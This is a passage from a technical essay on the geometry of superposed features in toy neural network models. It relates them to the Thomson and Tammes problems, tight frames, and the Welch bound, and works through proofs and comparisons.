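Seven points are the most informative case, because Thomson and Tammes disagree. The Tammes solution has one point at the top, three just above the equator and three well below it. Its twelve closest pairs have a cosine of 0.21. With unit vectors and zero biases, it saves 5.94, less than the 6.05 saved by the Thomson solution, a pentagon and a pair. With a suitable bias, it saves at least 6.84, compared with 6.76 for the pentagon and pair. L₁ by itself therefore favours the Tammes solution when the bias is free, but Elhage and colleagues found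 the pentagon and pair. Something else in the loss, or in training, must favour groups at right angles.

### What mathematicians have proved

Computers easily find good arrangements of charges, but proving that no other arrangement is better is hard. For 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 charges, the proof follows from a general theory by Henry Cohn and Abhinav Kumar. They call an arrangement universally optimal if it minimises every energy that is a completely monotonic function of the squared distance, meaning that the function is positive and decreasing and its successive derivatives alternate in sign. This broad class includes all the energies 1/r^s. The antipodal pair, triangle, tetrahedron, octahedron and icosahedron are all universally optimal, so each remains the best arrangement for its number of charges whichever energy in the class is used.

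Five charges are different because their best arrangement depends on the energy law. Schwartz (2010), in *The 5-Electron case of Thomson's Problem*, gave a computer-assisted proof that the triangular bipyramid is the unique minimum for the Coulomb energy. According to Kryvonos, Liehr and Taylor (2026), in *Energy minimization for eight points on the sphere*, Schwartz later proved that it stays optimal for 1/r^s only up to s ≈ 15.05. Just above that value, a pyramid with a square base is optimal.

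*On the Seven-particle Clusters of Lennard-Jones and Thomson* (2026) proves that the pentagonal bipyramid is the unique lowest-energy arrangement of seven charges. Kryvonos and colleagues (2026) proved the same of the square antiprism for eight charges, with t² ≈ 0.3141, and checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. They credit the main ideas to the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Their proof replaces the Coulomb energy with a polynomial that never exceeds it and equals it at the antiprism's four inner products. It then uses constraints on the relative positions of any three points to show that no arrangement of eight points has a lower polynomial energy than the antiprism.

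Cohn and Jeechul Woo had conjectured that for every completely monotonic energy, the best arrangement of eight points is a square antiprism whose height depends on the energy. In the same paper, Kryvonos and colleagues disproved this by finding energies for which no square antiprism is best. The antiprism is therefore less robust than the octahedron or the icosahedron, because not every repulsion produces it.

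For most larger numbers of points, we know only the best arrangements found so far. *Some spherical codes in S2 and their algebraic numbers* (2020) lists them for up to 65 points under three energies, and *Certified Improvements to Best-Known Thomson-Problem Configurations with a Search Pipeline* (2026) still reports better ones for numbers in the thousands. For the Tammes problem, proofs exist for 3 to 14 points and for 24 points.

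None of these results about charges applies directly to the toy model, because the energy in L₁ is zero for all angles of 90° or more, and a completely monotonic function can't be zero over a whole range of distances unless it is zero everywhere. When at most 2m features share m dimensions, they can avoid positive interference altogether, so no deep theorem is needed. For eight features in three dimensions, the antiprism does better than the other figures compared above, but the calculations don't rule out a better irregular arrangement.

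### Where the comparison breaks down

Elhage and colleagues called the two problems only "vaguely similar", and they derived the connection for unit vectors, zero biases and a fixed number of stored features. The energies of a single pair already look quite different:

| Angle between the two | Coulomb energy, 1/r | Toy-model energy, max(0, cos θ)² |
|---|---|---|
| 180° | 0.50 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.58 | 0 |
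| 90° | 0.71 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0° | infinite | 1 |

Charges always repel, but features stop repelling once they are 90° apart. Three charges confined to a circle must form an equilateral triangle, but three features in a plane have no interference in L₁ as long as all their angles are at least 90°. An antipodal pair with a third feature at right angles to both is therefore as good as the triangle.

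Inputs with two active features break this tie in favour of the alternative. For two unit vectors with inner product −c and zero biases, the average error when both are active is (2c² − c³)/3. The triangle has three such pairs with c = 1/2, for a total of 0.375. The alternative has one interfering pair with c = 1, for a total of 0.333. Its error is also lower when all three features are active, at 0.333 against 0.5. So with unit lengths and zero biases, the triangle has the higher loss at every sparsity. This conflicts with Elhage and colleagues' argument that (1,1,1) is the best direction to lose. The triangles in trained models must depend on adjusted lengths and biases, or on training that stops short of the lowest loss.

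Charges also differ from features in that two charges can never occupy the same point, because their energy would be infinite. Two features can share a direction with only a finite increase in loss, as some did in *Feature Geometry in Toy Models*. With unit vectors and zero bias, storing the second feature lowers the loss by 1 but the overlap raises it by 2, so dropping that feature would be better. The problem fixes the number of charges, whereas training determines how many features the network stores and how long each vector is.

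Coulomb energy is also a sum over pairs, so a third charge doesn't change the energy between the first two. The network's loss has this form only when one feature is active at a time. When several are active, their contributions combine before the ReLU acts, as in the hexagon's false reading of 1.13. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this effect matters less when each feature interferes with only a few others.

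The Thomson problem usually concerns a sphere in three dimensions, but the experiment with 400 features had 30 hidden dimensions, so it is not obvious why the three-dimensional solutions should appear there. Elhage and colleagues tentatively suggest that the best arrangements in many dimensions may often be combinations of small ones, each in its own one-, two- or three-dimensional subspace.

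## Why do features split into small groups at right angles?

For five, six and seven features, the three-dimensional figures found in trained toy models all consist of smaller figures at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues describe them as tegum products. The tegum product of two polytopes is the smallest convex shape that contains both when they lie in perpendicular subspaces and share a centre. Polytope Wiki credits the term to Wendy Krieger, who took it from the Latin *tegere*, "to cover", because the new shape covers its parts.

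The corners of the product are the corners of its factors, so both the features and the dimensions add up. A triangle (three features in two dimensions) and an antipodal pair (two in one) give five features in three dimensions:

| Figure | Factors | Features in three dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular bipyramid | Triangle and pair | 5 | 2/3 three times, 1/2 twice | 3/5 |
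| Octahedron | Three pairs | 6 | 1/2 six times | 1/2 |
| Pentagonal bipyramid | Pentagon and pair | 7 | 2/5 five times, 1/2 twice | 3/7 |

Features in a perpendicular factor contribute nothing to the denominator of D_i, so each feature has the same D_i it would have if its own factor were the whole figure. The scatter plot therefore has no lines at 3/5 or 3/7, because these values are averages over two kinds of features.

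In a model with 30 dimensions, whether features count as a bipyramid depends partly on how we group them. If the model contains ten triangles and ten pairs, all at right angles to one another, then any triangle forms a bipyramid with any pair. So the bipyramids are weak evidence that the network solves the Thomson problem in three dimensions. The tetrahedron and the square antiprism are better evidence, because neither splits into perpendicular parts.

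### Avoiding positive interference forces a split

In the toy model, negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active, so a network could avoid interference error in that case by storing its features with no positive inner products between them. A classical lemma shows that any set of nonzero vectors arranged this way splits into mutually perpendicular groups, each with k or k+1 vectors in k dimensions. At most 2m such vectors fit in m dimensions.

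Two vectors are in the same group if a chain of vectors connects them, where each vector in the chain has a negative inner product with the next. Vectors in different groups are perpendicular, and no group can be divided into two perpendicular parts.

Now suppose that the vectors in one group are not linearly independent. Some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, then adds up to the zero vector. We can choose its overall sign so that at least one coefficient is positive. Keeping the terms with positive coefficients on the left and moving the others to the right gives

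Σ_{i∈I} c_i v_i = Σ_{j∈J} d_j v_j, with every c_i > 0 and every d_j ≥ 0

Both sides are the same vector, u. Taking the inner product of the left side with the right side gives

u·u = Σ_{i∈I, j∈J} c_i d_j (v_i·v_j)

No term in this sum is positive, but u·u can't be negative, so u = 0. The inner product of u with any vector v_j in J is then zero, so Σ c_i (v_i·v_j) = 0. Again no term is positive, so each must be zero. Since every c_i is greater than zero, v_j is perpendicular to every vector in I. If J contained any vectors, the group would therefore split into two perpendicular parts, which contradicts the way we formed it. So J is empty, and all the coefficients are positive.

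There is only one such combination, apart from rescaling. If there were two, we could subtract a multiple of one from the other to make a coefficient zero, but we have just ruled out combinations with a zero coefficient. A group with exactly one dependency has one more vector than dimensions, which proves the first part of the lemma.

The limit is 2m because each group has at most one more vector than it has dimensions. Each group takes up at least one dimension, so there are at most m groups and at most m extra vectors. The total reaches 2m only if all the features are in antipodal pairs, with each pair on its own line.

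This proof follows Tumarkin's (2025) lecture notes, *Topics in Combinatorics IV, Term 2*, which use the lemma to classify finite reflection groups, the finite symmetry groups generated by mirrors. The mirrors cut space into regions, and the outward perpendiculars to any two walls of a region never have a positive inner product. Fuglede (2014), in *Hyperorthogonal family of vectors and the associated Gram matrix*, also proves that the split into groups is unique, so the Gram matrix determines which features belong together.

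If m + e features fill all m dimensions without positive interference, exactly e of the groups have one more feature than dimensions. For example, 45 features in 30 dimensions could form 15 triangles, or 15 pairs with 15 features on dimensions of their own. The k+1 vectors of such a group in k dimensions are the corners of a simplex with the origin inside it. So for up to 2m features, avoiding positive interference forces a product of simplexes, possibly alongside some independent features. Ivanov and colleagues derive perpendicular groups from a different assumption, that the features use up all the available capacity.

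### The simplexes need not be regular

The lemma determines how the features are grouped but not the exact shape of each group. Three features in a plane with gaps of 100°, 120° and 140° have no positive interference, just like three features arranged in an equilateral triangle.

Geometers have studied this freedom as a packing problem. Rankin, in *The Closest Packing of Spherical Caps in n Dimensions* (1955), proved that m+2 points on a sphere in m dimensions cannot all be more than 90° from one another. A regular simplex keeps m+1 points further apart than that, but for m+2 to 2m points the widest possible spacing is exactly 90°.

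Włodzimierz Kuperberg later described all the arrangements of m+2 to 2m points in m dimensions with no angle below 90°. Alfakih (2019) gives a short proof in *On Theorems of Šiňajová, Rankin and Kuperberg Concerning Spherical Point Configurations*. One of Alfakih's examples arranges five points in three dimensions as two antipodal pairs and a single vector, with the three groups at right angles to one another. A triangle at right angles to an antipodal pair has the same smallest angle, 90°, which is why the Tammes problem for five points has several solutions.

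The dimensions of the groups can also vary. Musin (2020), in *Majorization and minimal energy on spheres*, points out that six points in four dimensions can form a pair and a tetrahedron, or two triangles. He shows that the groups are regular simplexes if the points also minimise an energy that is a strictly convex, decreasing function of squared distance, with no angle allowed below 90°. Dragnev and Musin (2019), in *Log-optimal (d+2)-configurations in d-dimensions*, found that for m+2 points in m dimensions, the local minima of one such energy, the logarithmic energy, are two perpendicular regular simplexes even without the angle restriction.

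These energies keep pushing points apart beyond 90°, but the toy model's one-sided energy does not. Inputs with one active feature therefore can't make the network's simplexes regular, or determine whether they are pairs, triangles or tetrahedra when the number of stored features is fixed.

### Choosing between pairs, triangles and tetrahedra

A regular simplex in k dimensions holds k+1 features, and each has an inner product of −1/k with each of the k others. Each feature's squared interference therefore adds up to k × 1/k² = 1/k.

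| Group | Features per dimension | Summed squared interference per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 | 0 |
| Tetrahedron | 1.33 | 1/3 |
| Triangle | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 |

Each value in the middle column is 1 more than the value in the last column, because both follow from 1/D_i. Increasing the number of features per dimension therefore raises the interference by the same amount.

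Inputs with two active features show what that interference costs. Take features that are either on or off, each on with probability p, and give them unit vectors and zero biases. An active feature with one active partner in its group reads as 1 − 1/k instead of 1, a squared error of 1/k². With k possible partners, the expected error per feature is about p²/k. Reading a feature correctly instead of always answering 0 saves p, and one dimension holds 1 + 1/k features, so each dimension saves about

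(1 + 1/k)(p − p²/k)

When p is small, the first factor matters most and pairs save the most. By this formula, triangles overtake pairs at p = 0.4 and tetrahedra overtake triangles at about 0.55. But the formula ignores inputs where three features are active together, which are common at these densities. Including them removes the triangle's advantage, as long as the lengths stay at 1 and the biases at zero.

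Adjusting the lengths and biases restores the advantage. The next table gives the exact savings for on/off features, counting every combination of active features and using the best common length and bias for each figure. It assumes that there are more features than any of these figures can hold, and that the model outputs the average value of any feature it drops. Savings are scaled so that a dimension storing a single feature saves 1. These numbers are calculated from the model's definition and don't come from a published experiment.

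| Density p | Pairs | Triangles | Tetrahedra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.78 | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| 0.4 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

This is because the vectors of a pair cancel when both features are on, giving the same hidden value as when both are off. At p = 0.5, these two cases make up half of all inputs to the pair. In a triangle, only "all on" and "all off" give the same hidden value, and they make up a quarter of inputs. In a tetrahedron, they make up an eighth. With a positive bias, the network can output a value between 0 and 1 for these ambiguous inputs.

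This helps to explain the triangles in the experiments. It also fits the long plateau at 1/2, since pairs do clearly better than triangles and tetrahedra over most of the range. The other two do better only where features are dense, and there they hardly differ from each other or from dedicated dimensions.

The toy model's features take continuous values, so its crossover will be at a different density. The extreme case, where features are always active, supports the same conclusion. The best linear readout of a triangle is sometimes negative, and the ReLU improves it by raising those negative values to 0. For a pair, the best linear readout is never negative, so the ReLU makes no difference.

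### Many small subspaces or one large one

Jermyn (2022), in *Toy Models and Tegum Products*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considered the general problem of placing n features in m dimensions, with n larger than m. We can spread the features through the whole space, so that every pair overlaps slightly. Or we can divide the space into g perpendicular subspaces, each with m/g dimensions and n/g features. Most pairs are then exactly perpendicular, but features in the same subspace overlap more.

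Jermyn assumed that the loss is a sum over pairs, that perpendicular pairs add nothing to it, and that it grows with overlap. About n²/(2g) pairs share a subspace. If the typical cosine within a subspace is ε, the loss is roughly

L ≈ n² ℓ(ε) / (2g)

where ℓ(ε) is the loss from one pair. Dividing the space more finely lowers the number of interfering pairs but raises ε. The result depends on how steeply ℓ grows, which Jermyn measured by an exponent α, so that ℓ is proportional to ε^α. When α is close to 0, a slight overlap costs almost as much as a large one, and the best strategy is to have few overlapping pairs. When α is very large, only the worst overlap matters, and it is better to spread the features through one large space.

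To estimate ε, Jermyn used the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a high-dimensional space can hold many nearly perpendicular vectors. In the first version of the argument, Jermyn set ε proportional to √(ln N / D) for N vectors in D dimensions and derived a formula for the best number of subspaces. Aryan Bhatt pointed out in a comment that Jermyn had reversed a condition on α, and that the formula gave more subspaces as α increased, whereas Jermyn had concluded that it gave fewer.

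Jermyn traced the problem to a missing term. The fuller condition is

ε²/2 − ε³/3 ≥ 4 ln N / D

and its cubic term makes overlap grow faster as a subspace becomes crowded. This version has no simple formula for the optimum, so Jermyn computed it for 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions. For α up to 2, the best number of subspaces lies between the two extremes and falls as α increases. Slightly above α = 2, a single undivided space becomes best.

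Solving the condition gives about 49 subspaces for α = 1 and about 7 for α = 2, the exponent of the toy model's one-sided energy. The condition has no solution beyond 55 subspaces, and even with 55, each would have about 180 dimensions and 1,800 features. The argument therefore gives a reason to divide the space but can't explain groups of one, two or three dimensions. It also bounds the absolute value of the cosine, so it ignores the difference between positive and negative interference, which the lemma shows is decisive when there are few features.

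Jermyn used the loss expansion to relate α to sparsity. When features are very sparse, inputs with one active feature dominate, and negative biases remove small interference. Only the worst overlap remains, so α is effectively large and the subspaces should be large. When features are dense, all pairs interfere, so the average overlap matters more and the subspaces should be small.

The toy model fits this at high sparsity, where pentagons and square antiprisms need more dimensions than pairs. The pattern seems to reverse at low sparsity, where triangles and tetrahedra do best. They also need more dimensions than pairs, but they have lower interference. So groups do not consistently grow or shrink as features become sparser.

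### Do right angles require separate groups?

In the comments on Jermyn's post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wrote that perpendicular subspaces had at first seemed wasteful to him, because they leave much less freedom to spread the vectors out. In his example, dividing 1,000 vectors in 100 dimensions into two sets of 500, each with its own 50 dimensions, makes 250,000 pairs perpendicular, but the vectors within each set overlap more. Nanda suspected that some total amount of interference stays the same and that the network can only change how it is distributed.

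The squared inner products of n evenly spread unit vectors in m dimensions, including each vector with itself, add up to n²/m. For 1,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, the sum is 1,000²/100 = 10,000. Splitting them into two groups of 500, each in its own 50 dimensions at right angles to the other group, gives 2 × 500²/50, which is also 10,000. A loss that depended only on this sum would therefore be the same for both arrangements.

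Nanda still didn't see why separate subspaces should be the best way to get many right angles. Jermyn replied that interference of exactly zero implies separate subspaces. Nanda disagreed and gave the example of eight vectors spaced 45° apart in a plane. Each is perpendicular to two of the others, but the eight can't be divided into groups that are perpendicular to each other. He also imagined storing twice as many features as dimensions by using two complete sets of perpendicular axes, one rotated relative to the other.

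Jermyn accepted the point and compared the number of right angles instead. Counting each pair in both orders, g perpendicular subspaces give n²(1 − 1/g) perpendicular pairs, while n/m overlapping sets of axes give about nm. For the 1,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, two subspaces give 500,000 and overlapping axes give about 100,000. Jermyn added that some other arrangement might do better, and Nanda replied that he had meant his example only as a proof of concept.

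Nanda also guessed that m perpendicular lines with an equal number of vectors on each give the most right angles. Turán's theorem from graph theory confirms this, because no m+1 nonzero vectors in m dimensions can all be perpendicular to one another. He therefore found it odd that the toy model forms groups in two and three dimensions. But a line has only two directions, so a third feature on it must point the same way as one of the others, and the ReLU can't separate them. Storing more than two features per dimension without any two sharing a direction requires planes or larger subspaces.

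The lemma resolves Nanda's objection for up to 2m features if the network avoids positive interference. His eight vectors interfere positively because neighbours have a cosine of 0.71. With more than 2m features, some positive interference is inevitable, and the features need not form perpendicular groups.

Seven features in three dimensions is the smallest such case in more than two dimensions. The trained models form a pentagon and a pair, although the Tammes solution has a slightly lower loss on inputs with one active feature if the bias is free. The pentagon and pair has a lower loss on inputs with two active features. This comparison again uses on/off features, with the smallest bias and length corrections that reproduce every input with one active feature exactly. The squared errors over all 21 choices of two active features add up to 15.0 for the pentagon and pair and 16.2 for the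 Tammes solution.

The right angles account for much of the difference. Ten of the 21 choices combine a feature from the pentagon with one from the pair, and the network reproduces all ten without error. In the Tammes solution, all 21 choices cause some error. This supports Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that perpendicular groups help by limiting how many features interfere at once. However, an irregular arrangement of seven features could have a lower total error than either of these.

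## Does filling every dimension force exact shapes?

Features must also form perpendicular groups, whatever the sign of their interference, if their dimensionalities D_i add up to m, the number of hidden dimensions and the largest possible total. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, and showed that each group is spread evenly over its own dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues proved a closely related result and used it to explain the geometric figures in trained toy models. The grouping holds for any number of features, whereas the lemma about negative inner products applies only up to 2m features. But the assumption doesn't determine the shape of each group.

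### The frame operator of a triangle and a pair

For Ivanov and colleagues' example of a triangle (rock, paper and scissors) with a perpendicular pair (heads and tails), the weights and the frame operator F = WWᵀ are

```
      1/2    1/2   −1    0    0              3/2    0    0
W =   √3/2  −√3/2   0    0    0        F  =    0   3/2   0
       0      0     0    1   −1                0    0    2
```

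F multiplies every vector in the triangle's plane by 3/2 and every vector on the pair's axis by 2. These multipliers are the eigenvalues of F, and the plane and the axis are its eigenspaces. Each eigenvalue here is the number of features per dimension, since the triangle has three features in two dimensions and the pair has two in one.

The Gram matrix WᵀW has the same nonzero eigenvalues as F, but reordering the features rearranges the entries of WᵀW. Reordering doesn't change F, because F is the sum Σ W_iW_iᵀ, with one term per feature.

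### The bound and its proof

Assume that the features span all m dimensions, so that F has an inverse. (If they don't, the same proof works within the space they span, with the rank of W in place of m.) The leverage of feature i is

ℓ_i = W_iᵀ F⁻¹ W_i

To picture this, rescale the hidden space along the eigenspaces of F until the total squared projection of all features is 1 in every direction. The leverage is the squared length of feature i after that rescaling. The leverages always add up to m, because

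Σ ℓ_i = trace(F⁻¹ Σ W_iW_iᵀ) = trace(F⁻¹F) = m

It remains to show that D_i never exceeds ℓ_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (a·b)² ≤ ‖a‖²‖b‖² for any two vectors, with equality only if they are parallel. Let a = F^(1/2) W_i and b = F^(−1/2) W_i. Their inner product is ‖W_i‖², so

‖W_i‖⁴ ≤ (W_iᵀ F W_i)(W_iᵀ F⁻¹ W_i)

Dividing by W_iᵀFW_i turns the left side into D_i and the right side into ℓ_i. So D_i ≤ ℓ_i for every feature, and the dimensionalities add up to at most m.

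Two unit vectors 60° apart in a plane have a total dimensionality of 1.6, below the bound of 2. Each has a leverage of 1 but a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The eigenvalues of F are 3/2 along the line midway between the vectors and 1/2 perpendicular to it, and each vector has a component in both directions.

### What equality forces

If the total is exactly m, then D_i = ℓ_i for every feature with a nonzero vector, and a and b are parallel. This means that

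F W_i = λ W_i

for some eigenvalue λ, so each feature lies entirely in one eigenspace. Eigenspaces with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, which separates the features into groups that don't interfere with one another.

Within a group, the terms W_iW_iᵀ add up to λ times the identity on the group's subspace, so the group is a tight frame. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) explains that mathematicians value tight frames because they make it simple to recover a vector from its inner products with the frame vectors. For any vector h in the subspace, scaling each frame vector by its inner product with h, adding the results and dividing by λ gives exactly h.

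This recovers the hidden vector but not the input that produced it. Suppose the corners of a triangle stand for red, green and blue, as in an example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) then have the same hidden vector.

For a feature in a single eigenspace, the dimensionality simplifies to

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / λ

If p features of equal length fill d dimensions, their dimensionalities are equal and add up to d, so each is d/p, as in the trained models.

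Equal lengths are an extra assumption, though. Scherlis and colleagues proved that any list of dimensionalities between 0 and 1 that adds up to m is possible. For example, three vectors in a plane can have dimensionalities of 1/2, 3/4 and 3/4. The angles between them are about 125°, 125° and 109°, and the vector with dimensionality 1/2 is the shortest. This arrangement has no positive interference and meets the bound exactly, but none of its features would fall on the 2/3 line.

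Equal lengths don't explain the missing line at 3/5 either. Five unit vectors arranged like the ribs of an umbrella, at equal angles around an axis and each with a component of 1/√3 along it, form a tight frame in three dimensions, and each has a dimensionality of 3/5. A triangle and an opposite pair perpendicular to its plane also fill three dimensions with five features, so the bound doesn't distinguish between the two arrangements. The loss is lower for the triangle and pair because they have no positive inner products, while each rib has an inner product of 0.54 with two neighbours.

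### How close trained models come

In Ivanov and colleagues' sweep of 3,200 training runs, the total stayed close to m but dropped slightly at high sparsity. The drop comes from features that spread over several eigenspaces. The weight matrices kept their full rank, so unused dimensions don't explain it.

The theorem requires exact equality, so Ivanov and colleagues also derived a bound for totals close to m. The slack of feature i is the fraction by which D_i falls below ℓ_i. If the total is within a fraction ε of m, features with a slack of at least τ hold at most a fraction ε/τ of the total leverage. For example, if the total is 1% below m, features with a slack of 10% or more hold at most a tenth of the leverage.

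But a feature can spread widely with very little slack. If p_k is the fraction of its squared length in the eigenspace with eigenvalue λ_k, then

D_i / ℓ_i = 1 / [(Σ p_k λ_k)(Σ p_k/λ_k)]

A feature divided equally between eigenspaces with eigenvalues 3/2 and 2, the values for a triangle and a pair, has a ratio of 48/49, so it loses only 2% of its share. A total 2% below m is therefore compatible with features that don't fall into separate groups at all. With 1,024 features, random unit vectors would reach about 98.6% of the bound in 16 dimensions but only about 67% in 512, so a near-complete total is stronger evidence in the larger models.

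In a second, more direct test in the sweep, Ivanov and colleagues measured how much of each feature's squared length lay in its main eigenspace, and checked whether D_i rose in proportion to ‖W_i‖² with slope 1/λ. Features were more concentrated in single eigenspaces at low sparsity than at high sparsity.

The theory is awkward as an explanation of polytopes, which form when features are sparse, because it also fits the case where features are always active and form no recognisable figure. In the always-active case, WᵀW is close to a projection. All the nonzero eigenvalues of a projection are 1, so every feature lies in one eigenspace and the feature dimensionalities add up to exactly m.

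Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that they have verified full use of capacity only in toy models, and that nobody has directly measured whether each feature in other networks lies in a single eigenspace. They attribute their unusually clean results mainly to the toy model being an autoencoder, in which the gradient acts only through the Gram matrix.

### Naming a figure with an association scheme

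To identify the figure within a group, Ivanov and colleagues use association schemes, developed for the design of experiments. An association scheme sorts all pairs of points into kinds. In a pentagon, two points can be the same, neighbours or non-neighbours. Every point must have the same number of partners of a given kind. Pairs of the same kind must also relate to the other points in the same way. For example, every pair of neighbours must have the same number of other points that are a neighbour of one and a non-neighbour of the other.

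We can write each kind of pair as a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every pair of that kind. All the tables in a scheme share a set of perpendicular subspaces, called strata, and each table multiplies every vector in a given stratum by the same number. If the inner product of two features depends only on the kind of pair they form, the Gram matrix is a weighted sum of these tables, so it also multiplies every vector in a given stratum by the same number.

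The simplex has the simplest scheme, because any two different corners are related in the same way. For p corners, the tables are the identity I and J − I, where J is the table of all ones. There are two strata: the direction (1,1,…,1), and everything perpendicular to it. The Gram matrix of the simplex is

M = p/(p−1) × (I − J/p)

which multiplies the first stratum by 0 and the second by p/(p−1).

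Conversely, suppose that p unit vectors form a tight frame in p−1 dimensions. Their Gram matrix M is zero along a single unit vector v and multiplies everything perpendicular to v by λ, so M = λ(I − vvᵀ). Each diagonal entry of M is 1, so λ(1 − v_i²) = 1 for every i. The entries of v therefore all have size 1/√p, but their signs can differ. M is the Gram matrix above if the signs all agree; otherwise, some of the vectors are the negatives of simplex corners. Checking that the p vectors add up to zero rules out these reversed versions.

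Schemes with more than two strata are harder to use. Ivanov and colleagues state that a group is an instance of a scheme if and only if the eigenspaces of its Gram matrix coincide with the strata. A tight frame with more features than dimensions has only two Gram eigenspaces, with eigenvalues 0 and λ, but the pentagon's scheme has three strata, of dimensions 1, 2 and 2. The pentagon's Gram matrix has eigenvalue 5/2 on one of the two-dimensional strata and 0 on the other two strata. The condition therefore holds for the pentagon only if an eigenspace may combine several strata, which is how their proof uses it.

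The scheme alone doesn't determine the figure either. The eight corners of a square antiprism, taken alternately from the top and bottom squares, have the same scheme as the corners of a regular octagon. To tell the two apart, we also need to know which strata have a nonzero eigenvalue.

### Different figures with the same eigenvalues

Dividing features into tight frames leaves many possible shapes for groups other than the simplex, although Ivanov and colleagues call this division "a complete description of the geometries learned" in toy models. In the plane, unit vectors form a tight frame exactly when doubling all their angles gives vectors that sum to zero. For five vectors, this condition fixes two of the five angles and rotation accounts for one more, which leaves two that can vary freely. The regular pentagon is one member of this family, and every member has D_i = 2/5.

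The next table pairs trained figures with others that have the same eigenvalue and dimensionality. The second figure for five features is a triangle and two perpendicular vectors in the same plane, one of which coincides with a corner of the triangle. Interference is the sum of a feature's squared positive inner products with the others, averaged over all features of unit length.

| Features and dimensions | λ | D_i | Trained figure | Interference | Another figure | Interference |
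|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 2 | 3/2 | 2/3 | Triangle | 0 | Triangle with one vector reversed | 0.33 |
| 5 in 2 | 5/2 | 2/5 | Pentagon | 0.19 | Triangle and two perpendicular vectors | 0.70 |
| 6 in 3 | 2 | 1/2 | Octahedron | 0 | One corner of an icosahedron and its five neighbours | 0.67 |
| 8 in 3 | 8/3 | 3/8 | Square antiprism | 0.26 | Cube | 0.33 |

The trained figure has less interference in every row, but neither the eigenvalues nor D_i reflect this. Minimizing the loss also doesn't require an exactly tight frame. For instance, the antiprism with the lowest interference has a total dimensionality of about 2.991 instead of 3.

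The eigenspaces also can't separate the octahedron into its three antipodal pairs. The pairs are at right angles to one another, but each has the eigenvalue 2, so F is 2 times the identity and all three dimensions form one eigenspace. The same problem affects the most prominent result for trained models, the plateau at 1/2. If 60 features form 30 perpendicular pairs of the same length, all 30 dimensions share one eigenvalue. The triangle and pair in the opening example separate only because their eigenvalues differ.

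Scherlis and colleagues avoid this by first splitting the features into perpendicular blocks until no block can be split further. They then prove that each block is a tight frame. To find the blocks, we link any two features with a nonzero inner product, and each connected group is a block. An octahedron, for example, gives three blocks of two features. With trained weights, we have to choose how small an inner product counts as zero.

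The signed inner products between features in a block must still match those of the proposed polytope, once the features are rescaled to unit length and suitably ordered. For a pentagon, this means the five features must form a single ring of neighbours.

### Full capacity without polytopes

Scherlis and colleagues also studied a model that fills all its dimensions without forming small figures. Its target is a single number, Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i, and its output is ‖Wx‖² + b. For independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss with the best bias is

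(K − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

where K is the average of x_i⁴, which grows as the inputs become sparser. This loss squares every inner product, whatever its sign. The interference of feature i with all the others is ‖W_i‖⁴(1/D_i − 1), so the whole loss depends only on the lengths and dimensionalities.

At the lowest loss, the model uses all the available capacity. If K is above 3 and the features are equally important, the best solution gives each of the n features a dimensionality of m/n, and any tight frame of the right length achieves it. Scherlis and colleagues found that the trained weights form one large, irregular block, apart from features that the model ignores or gives a dimension of their own. A network can therefore fill every dimension without the loss favoring a polytope.

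They suggest that the ReLU output model forms small blocks because these allow more freedom in the lengths of its vectors. Within a block, D_i is proportional to the squared length, so a longer vector must have a larger D_i. A pentagon beside an antipodal pair can break this rule only because the two are in separate blocks. With Chen and colleagues' best solution for inputs with one active feature, the pentagon's vectors have squared length 1.37 and a D_i of 2/5, while the pair's have squared length 1 and a D_i of 1/2.

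## What is the most even arrangement when features far outnumber dimensions?

The geometric figures found in trained toy models hold at most 8/3 features per dimension. With ten or a hundred features per dimension, overlap is widespread, and the question is how evenly a network can spread it. The Welch bound limits how small the largest overlap can be. For any n unit vectors in m dimensions, with n > m, at least one pair has an absolute inner product of √((n−m)/(m(n−1))) or more.

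### Deriving the Welch bound

As in the calculation for the linear model, the Gram matrix of n unit vectors has trace n and rank at most m, so its squared entries add up to at least n²/m. The sum reaches this minimum only when the m largest eigenvalues are equal.

Removing the n diagonal entries, which are all 1, leaves

Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)² ≥ n²/m − n = n(n−m)/m

This sum has n(n−1) terms, so the mean squared inner product is at least (n−m)/(m(n−1)). The largest term can't be smaller than the mean, and taking the square root gives the bound:

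max |W_i·W_j| ≥ √((n−m)/(m(n−1)))

The left side is the coherence of the vectors, which the next table compares with the bound for some familiar figures. An icosahedron has twelve corners in six opposite pairs, so the diagonals joining opposite corners give six directions if we keep one end of each.

| Figure | n | m | Welch bound | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
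| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Six diagonals of the icosahedron | 6 | 3 | 1/√5 ≈ 0.447 | 1/√5 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.612 | 0.809 |
| Square antiprism (tight frame) | 8 | 3 | 0.488 | 0.805 |
| Three antipodal pairs | 6 | 3 | 0.447 | 1 |

As we add features, the bound rises quickly at first and then levels off. In 100 dimensions it is 0.010 for 101 features, 0.071 for 200 and 0.095 for 1,000, and it never reaches 1/√100 = 0.1.

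### Equiangular tight frames

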